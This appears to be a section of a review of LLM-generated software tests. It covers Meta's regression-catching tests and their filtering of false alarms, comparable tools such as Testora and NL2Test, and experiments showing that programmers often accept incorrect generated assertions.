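The rules in step 7 check for patterns that Meta's engineers noticed while reviewing candidates by hand. Some patterns suggest a false alarm, such as a test that depends on a badly built mock, requires one function to call another a fixed number of times, or requires items to appear in a particular order. Others make a real bug more likely, such as a value that flips from true to false although nobody edited the expression that computes it. Any new behaviour is suspicious if the change was meant only to tidy the code or add logging.

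The rules also account for how much work a false alarm would create. An engineer can tell within seconds whether a yes/no value was supposed to flip, but may need far longer to decide whether a new order of items in a large data structure matters. Becker and colleagues think they could tolerate ten times as many false alarms of the first kind as of the second for each real bug.

The language models get the test, the details of its failure, the code change and the inferred intent. Llama 3.3 70B answers yes or no when asked whether the failure is unexpected, and the probability it assigns to that answer is converted to a score between −1 and 1. Separately, several models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, rate the likelihood that the failure indicates a bug as high, medium or low, and the system takes the median rating.

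On 600 candidates that engineers had also examined by hand, discarding those with the lowest model scores cut the reviewing work by about 70%. More than 98% of the discarded candidates were false alarms, but a footnote in the paper explains that this figure means little. Almost all the candidates were false alarms, so a filter that rejected everything would score about as well. The more important question is whether the filter discarded any real bugs. Becker and colleagues believe it didn't, but they don't give a measured rate.

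They also compared the scores for changes that engineers had accepted with the scores for changes that had been abandoned, reverted or sent back. For the simpler workflow, the rules and both model scores indicated a real bug significantly more often when the change had been turned down. For the intent-aware workflow, none of these three differences was significant, and candidate catches were somewhat more common among accepted changes (17%) than among the others (about 11%). The clearest evidence that the filter works therefore comes from the simpler workflow, which found fewer candidates. Engineers drop changes for many reasons besides bugs, so their decisions are a rough guide to whether a change contained one.

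The rules and the two model scores also hardly agreed with one another. Agreement among all three was 0.01 on a standard measure where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Becker and colleagues conclude that the three probably complement each other. This could be true, since a rule can spot a broken mock and a model can notice that a result contradicts the purpose of the change. But agreement would be about as low if one of the three added mostly noise.

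### What 41 engineers answered

Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, Meta asked 41 engineers whether the behaviour that a test had exposed was expected. Eight of these reports turned out to be real bugs. Four would have caused severe failures in production, according to an analysis of each case against Meta's usual criteria. Two of the others led engineers to add protective code, and for the last two the authors abandoned their changes. (One sentence in the paper gives seven bugs instead of eight, but the abstract and the percentages for the 41 reports use eight.)

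Becker and colleagues count the other 33 reports as false alarms, so by their count 19.5% of the reports were correct. For most of the 33, the only evidence is the engineer's answer. An engineer who had misunderstood the requirement would say that the wrong behaviour was intended, so a few of the 33 may have been real bugs.

The engineers reported that dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes at most, so even at five minutes each, the 33 would have taken less than three hours altogether. That seems well worth the time to stop four severe failures. The estimate leaves out computing time and the work of Meta's own team, in which up to four people went through 600 candidates, although some of that work was needed only once, to develop the rules.

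People chose which candidates were worth an engineer's time, so the 19.5% doesn't describe an automatic system. If Meta sent every candidate straight to the author, the share of real bugs would almost certainly be much lower. The sample is also small, with 8 successes in 41, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 10% to 34%.

The choice of risky changes also affects the results. Becker and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that 5% to 20% of bugs are serious, and they see the higher share in their sample as a sign that picking risky changes works. But with only eight bugs, the true share of serious bugs could be anywhere between about a fifth and four fifths. The people who selected the reports may also have preferred the alarming ones. A company that ran the same system on all its changes should expect fewer bugs per test and a smaller share of serious ones.

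The paper doesn't report how many regressions the system missed, so readers can't tell whether the eight bugs it caught were most of those in the risky changes or a small fraction.

All of the researchers work at Meta, which also owns the code and decided what counted as a severe failure. Outsiders can't repeat the study. The paper includes most of the figures that weaken its case, but the company's publicity is less careful. Meta (2026) writes in a February blog post that catching tests "only require human review when a bug is actually caught", although four out of five messages in the trial went to engineers whose changes had no confirmed bug.

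According to the same post, these tests need no maintenance because they never enter the code base. In one month, however, the two workflows wrote 8,797 tests, of which 7,987 passed on the proposed change, and Becker and colleagues suggest keeping such passing tests as hardening tests. Any that Meta kept would need maintenance and could lock in a bug, like other regression tests.

### Similar tools outside Meta

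*Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation (Experience Paper)* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a large deployment of hardening tests at a consumer internet company. The paper, from Fudan University and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, describes a tool called NL2Test. Its tests are broader than unit tests because they cover whole sequences of requests between services. A tester describes a scenario in plain language, such as adding a hashtag to one's favourites, and records the network traffic while carrying it out. The tool picks out the relevant requests and writes assertions from the description, for instance that the list of favourites now contains the hashtag. It then checks that the fields named in the assertions exist in the recorded responses.

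In the nine months from March 2025, NL2Test generated 3,196 tests and engineers adopted 2,730 of them (85.4%). This rate is higher than ACH's, but NL2Test's users had asked for a test of a particular scenario and ACH's reviewers hadn't, so the comparison means little. Neither tool's adoption rate shows how many bugs its tests later caught.

The closest independent check on Meta's catching tests comes from open-source software. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) describes Testora, which runs generated tests on a Python project before and after a pull request and compares the outputs. When they differ, a language model reads the pull request's title, description, commit messages and discussion, then answers five questions about each difference, such as whether the test used the function in a way its documentation allows and whether the new output matches the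 developer's intent.

A pull request to SciPy was meant only to let a function for estimating entropy accept more types of array, but it also changed the function's result for the same fourteen numbers from 2.3588 to 2.5285. The pull request's description didn't explain this difference, so Testora reported it, and the developers confirmed the bug and fixed it.

Testora found 19 regressions in changes that the developers of four well-known projects had already merged. Six had since been corrected. Pradel reported the other 13, and the developers confirmed 10. The developers had no stake in the tool, so their confirmations are stronger evidence than Meta's, although Pradel had checked each report by hand before sending it.

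Pradel also measured the filtering step, for which Meta gives no comparable figures. He labelled 164 differences himself, 139 as intended and 25 as unintended. Testora's model, GPT-4o-mini, flagged 60% of the unintended differences, and 58% of its flags were correct, which works out to 15 of the 25 found and 11 false alarms. These figures exclude differences that no test triggered.

Testora's tests triggered a difference in only 100 of the 525 pull requests it examined, partly because many changes are in internal functions that users can't call directly. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) addresses this by tracing the program's calls backwards from the changed function to a public one and telling the model to start there. After each round, it also tells the model which changed lines its tests haven't reached in the old or new version. These tests exposed a difference in 78.2% of 463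 pull requests, 99 more pull requests than earlier methods did on the same set. Combined with Testora's filter, they also found regressions that the earlier methods had missed.

Most of those differences will be intended, since developers usually change code to change what it does. A tool that reported every difference would interrupt developers on nearly four pull requests in five. Better test generation therefore makes the filter more important, and in Pradel's sample the filter missed 10 of the 25 unintended differences.

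## How well programmers judge generated assertions

With Meta's catching tests, an engineer has to answer a question about one changed result. Many other proposals for using generated tests require more of the developer, who must read the model's assertions and reject the wrong ones. This review helps only to the extent that developers notice the errors.

### An experiment with 86 programmers

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well programmers judge generated assertions. They used 26 short Python functions from HumanEval, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion that GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4 had written for an earlier study. Each of the 86 participants, two thirds of them professional developers, saw up to ten functions with one assertion each. The researchers told them to assume the function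 was correct and asked whether the assertion described its behaviour.

These assertions were postconditions, which state a rule that should hold for every input instead of the expected result for one input. A postcondition for the shop could be `assert ret == 0 or total < 50`, where `ret` is the price the function returned. It is correct because it never rejects a right price, but it is incomplete because a function that shipped everything free would also pass. An incorrect postcondition rejects a right answer on at least one valid input.

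| Participants' judgement | Correct assertions | Incorrect assertions |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 74% | 51% |
| "Incorrect" | 26% | 49% |

Participants accepted correct assertions more often than incorrect ones, so they did better than random guessing, but they still accepted half of the incorrect assertions. The difference in acceptance rates is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), though the researchers had not predicted it. They designed the experiment to study explanatory comments and found the difference during early analysis.

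The averages hide big differences between functions. The next table shows the three functions with the largest gaps and the two with the smallest.

| Function | Recognised the correct assertion | Recognised the incorrect assertion |
|---|---|---|
| `common` | 92% | 10% |
| `has_close_elements` | 77% | 18% |
| `any_int` | 82% | 75% |
| `choose_num` | 61% | 60% |
| `match_parens` | 18% | 82% |

Each assertion received only about 14 judgements on average, so the individual percentages are rough. Most people rejected both `match_parens` assertions, including the correct one.

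### An assertion that looks right

The function `common` takes two lists and returns the values they share, sorted and without repeats. With the variables renamed and the line split in two, the incorrect assertion is:

```
matches = [v for v in l1 if v in l2 and ret.count(v) == 1]
assert ret == sorted(matches)
```

Suppose the lists are [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], and the function correctly returns [1]. The assertion then goes through the first list. It keeps both 1s, because 1 is in the second list and occurs once in the returned list, and drops the 2. That gives [1, 1], which differs from [1], so the assertion fails even though the function is correct.

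The condition `ret.count(v) == 1` counts values in the returned list, which has no repeats, so it doesn't remove repeats even though it looks as if it does. The two examples in the docstring don't expose the mistake because neither has a repeated value in its first list.

The correct assertion for `common` requires every returned value to be in both lists and the result to be sorted without repeats. The 92% who judged it correct were right, but it would miss a serious fault, because a function that always returned an empty list would also pass.

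Running the function on random short lists could have exposed the incorrect assertion automatically, because the code was known to be correct. Developers need human judgement mainly when the code may be wrong and reviewers can't rely on it. A plausible bug may then mislead people as it misleads models, so reviewers could do worse in practice than they did here.

### Confidence, time and explanations

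Participants rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they had judged it correctly. A team therefore couldn't use reviewers' confidence to decide which assertions need a second look.

| Average time per assertion | Judged rightly | Judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct assertion | 103 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Incorrect assertion | 123 seconds | 97 seconds |

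Participants who recognised an incorrect assertion took about a quarter longer than those who accepted it. Careful reading may have helped them, but working out a counterexample also takes time, so the figures don't show that telling reviewers to slow down would help them catch errors.

Comments explaining the assertions did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they were exact, though the researchers had expected them to help. Each assertion came with no comment or with one written by a model, which either described the assertion exactly or was stricter, looser, or a mixture of both. People judged 54% of assertions correctly with a looser comment and 63% with none, yet they felt more confident with the looser comment (4.25 against 3.99). The only significant difference in accuracy was between looser and exact comments (p = 0.037), and the researchers did not correct for multiple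 comparisons, so the harm from looser comments is less certain than the lack of benefit from exact ones. Comments also added 11 to 20 seconds per assertion.

One likely reason is that an exact comment on an incorrect assertion accurately describes the wrong rule. The reader still has to compare that rule with the docstring. A looser comment may leave out the condition that is wrong.

Participants also rated how completely each assertion described the function. For correct assertions, these ratings had a correlation of 0.18 with an earlier measurement of how many faulty versions of the function each assertion catches. The researchers conclude that developers can tell stronger assertions from weaker ones. This is true on average, but the correlation explains about 3% of the variation in the rankings, so the ratings would be of little help in judging any one assertion.

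Programming experience, Python skill, practice with assertions and use of language models didn't predict accuracy either, so assigning the review to a senior developer may not solve the problem.

### How ten developers reasoned

To find out why people miss errors, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more developers to think aloud while judging assertions for the five functions in the table above. Each judged three incorrect assertions and two correct ones. The developers used five strategies, often several at once:

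- matching each part of the assertion with a part of the function or its description
- following the data through the assertion step by step
- trying an example that the assertion accepts
- trying an example that it wrongly rejects
- relying on a feeling that it looked right or wrong

Matching each requirement to a part of the assertion works well when the assertion omits a requirement. One developer noticed at once that an assertion for `any_int` didn't check that the numbers were integers. The strategy fails on `common`, because "sorted", "unique" and "common" each seem to have a counterpart in the incorrect assertion. A reader has to try a list with a repeated value to see the mistake.

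Developers used counterexamples in 18 of the 29 cases where they thought an assertion was wrong. In 14 of those 18 cases, they already suspected the assertion was wrong and wanted confirmation. They only occasionally tried to disprove an assertion that looked right.

Of the 50 judgements, 11 were wrong, and 7 of those came from the 12 cases where the developer relied at least partly on intuition. Overall accuracy was 78%, well above the roughly 56% expected from the survey's results for the same functions. Explaining their reasoning to an interviewer may make people more careful, though ten developers are too few to be sure.

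### What such a review would remove

Suppose a model writes 100 assertions, 10 of them wrong, and a reviewer judges them as accurately as the survey participants did.

| | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Accepted | 67 | 5 | 7% |
| Rejected | 23 | 5 | 17% |

The reviewer accepts about 72 of 100 assertions, and about 5 of those are wrong. This lowers the error rate only from 10% to 7%, and the reviewer rejects a quarter of the correct assertions. At the average times in the experiment, the review takes nearly three hours, or about 35 minutes for each wrong assertion removed.

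Whatever the starting error rate, a programmer's acceptance multiplies the odds that an assertion is wrong by about 0.69, which is the acceptance rate for wrong assertions (0.51) divided by the rate for correct ones (0.74). If half of the assertions were wrong at the start, about 41% of the accepted ones would be wrong.

If a second reviewer's mistakes were independent of the first's, keeping only the assertions both accepted would lower the error rate to 5% but discard 45% of the correct assertions. The gain would probably be smaller in practice because reviewers' mistakes overlap. For `common`, nine in ten people accepted the same wrong assertion.

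The calculation assumes the conditions of the experiment, where about half of the assertions were wrong. Reviewers who rarely see errors would probably accept more assertions, both correct and incorrect. The functions were short, and the assertions were general rules instead of whole tests. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, or subtler ones. The participants also had no stake in the code and received a $12 gift card, whereas a developer responsible for a function knows its purpose better and has more reason to check.

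### The same gap before language models

Kaufman and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap. People may trust what an AI system writes, or wrong statements may be harder to recognize than correct ones. An older experiment supports the second explanation, because its assertions came from a conventional program rather than an AI system. In *Understanding User Understanding* (2012), Staats, Hong and colleagues asked 30 students to mark rules for one of three Java classes as correct or incorrect. The rules came from Daikon, a tool that monitors a running program and records properties that held every time.

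On average, the students misjudged between 9% and 32% of the correct rules and between 26% and 59% of the incorrect ones, depending on the class and the university. All six groups did worse on the incorrect rules. Staats and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that readers accept a rule unless they think of a counterexample, but they were surprised that students rejected so many correct rules. Grades, experience and the complexity of the program did not clearly explain who did well. The undergraduates had 35 minutes for about 85 rules, or about 25 seconds each, a quarter of the time Kaufman's participants took.

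### Asking about one input and one output

A question about a single case is easier to answer than one about a general rule. For example, a shop assistant who can't read `ret == 0 or total < 50` can still say what an order of 50 should cost.

In *CrowdOracles*, Pastore, Mariani and Fraser (2013) asked paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, to judge generated assertions. The workers saw tests that EvoSuite had written for faulty Java classes, along with the documentation but not the code. One test asserted that a newly created stack is not empty.

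With no entry requirement, the workers answered only 38% of the questions correctly and recognised a fifth of the wrong assertions. When the researchers admitted only people who had passed a short quiz, accuracy rose to 90% on the simple class and the workers recognised 86% of the wrong assertions. When they recognised an assertion as wrong, they supplied a correct replacement 87% of the time.

Accuracy fell to 69% for four tests from libraries with less clear documentation, and 43% of the assertions that workers called wrong were correct. A vote among five workers, with a 60% majority required, gave the right decision on 93% of the simple assertions but only 52% of the hard ones. With 20 workers, the figure for hard assertions was still only 57%, because many workers misread the documentation in the same way.

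Each answer, meaning one worker's judgment of one test, cost 15 to 20 cents. The wait was a bigger obstacle, with a median of four days to collect five qualified answers and 17 days to collect ten. These figures describe the website at that time, but they show that screening reviewers takes time and money.

### Questions that separate candidate programs

A tool can also choose which case to ask about. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system that has a model write several programs and several tests, runs every program on every test, and shows the user the test that splits the programs most evenly. TiCoder scores each test by dividing the size of the smaller group by the size of the larger.

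In the CodeT example, six of the nine shop programs use `total > 50` and three use the correct comparison. The test "80 gives 0" scores 0 because every program passes it. The test "50 gives 0" scores 3/6, or 0.5, because three programs pass and six fail, so the user sees this test. If the user answers "yes", all six faulty programs are removed, whereas CodeT's rule would have picked one of them.

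Fifteen programmers worked on three small tasks, using a different version of the assistant for each. They had to find the correct program among five suggestions, or say that none was correct. Two versions first asked the programmer about two tests and removed the programs that contradicted the answers.

| What the assistant showed first | Right answers | Average time | Reported mental load (0 to 100) |
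|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| An input and an output, to confirm or reject | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| An input only, with the output left to the user | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The 84% is significantly higher than the 40%, and both versions with tests significantly reduce mental load, but the differences in time are not significant. Part of the gain may come from having fewer programs left to read.

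One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the output confirmed it, but half of those who had to supply the output themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might have accepted 3 if the assistant had displayed it. In another task, both displayed outputs were wrong and every participant rejected them, but six tests are too few to show how often people would accept a wrong output.

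In this system, a mistaken answer removes every correct program, so the researchers recommend letting users skip a question. With a simulated user who always answers correctly, one question raised GPT-4-turbo's share of solved MBPP problems from 70% to 81%. The researchers call such results an upper bound. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues for having users approve tests as a statement of what they want. He cites the user study as evidence from 15 professional developers, but the original paper's participant table lists nine of them as academics.

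Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, made the method more tolerant of mistakes. In their system, APEL, a wrong answer makes the right program less probable without removing it. Suppose a model gives the faulty shop program a probability of 2/3 and the correct one 1/3, and the person answering is right 90% of the time. If that person says an order of 50 ships free, the correct program's probability rises to

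(1/3 × 0.9) / (1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.1) ≈ 82%

A second person who independently gives the same answer raises it to about 98%.

Zhong and colleagues applied this to database queries with a system called APEL. Eleven people who couldn't program saw a question in English, a tiny database and several possible results, and chose the result they thought was right. For "students who have both cat and dog pets", the database contained two students named Alice, one with a cat and one with a dog, so a query that matched first names would wrongly return Alice. Over 240 questions, the participants' answers identified the correct query 75% of the time. The database experts who originally wrote the queries were equally accurate, while the model's own first choice was correct 59% of the time. Two of the researchers used APEL itself to decide which queries were correct, so the results may favour it slightly.

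### How people spend their time when a model helps

Outside such experiments, programmers review tests while also writing them. In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present*, Ramler, Straubinger and colleagues (2025) gave 30 master's students an hour to find planted defects in a Java library using any language model they liked. The students had the documentation but not the source code, so the model couldn't copy the faults. The comparison group was students who did the same task by hand in a 2012 study.

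| Average per student | With a language model | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 59.3 | 27.1 |
| Defects found | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| Tests that failed without a defect | 5.1 | 2.7 |

About 9% of the tests written with a model were false alarms, compared with 10% of those written by hand. Students who used a model each handed in more wrong tests only because they handed in more tests, and their number of false alarms per defect found was only slightly higher (0.78, compared with 0.73 by hand). The two groups were more than a decade apart, and a few students in the newer one withheld their results, so the model may not account for all of the improvement. *How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing* (2025) reports that the most common errors in students' work with ChatGPT were subtle mismatches in assertions.

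Models also change how people divide their time. *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026) compared students who used general AI assistants with students who used TestCompass, a tool that shows coverage and recommends what to test next but doesn't write the tests. On one exercise, the TestCompass users spent 73% of their time working on the tests themselves, and the AI users spent 32%. The AI users spent a much larger share of their time consulting the assistant and were less likely to run the tests and inspect the results. But their tests weren't clearly worse. In one comparison, 2.6% of their tests were erroneous, against 11.0% of the TestCompass users' tests. In the other, almost no tests were erroneous in either group.
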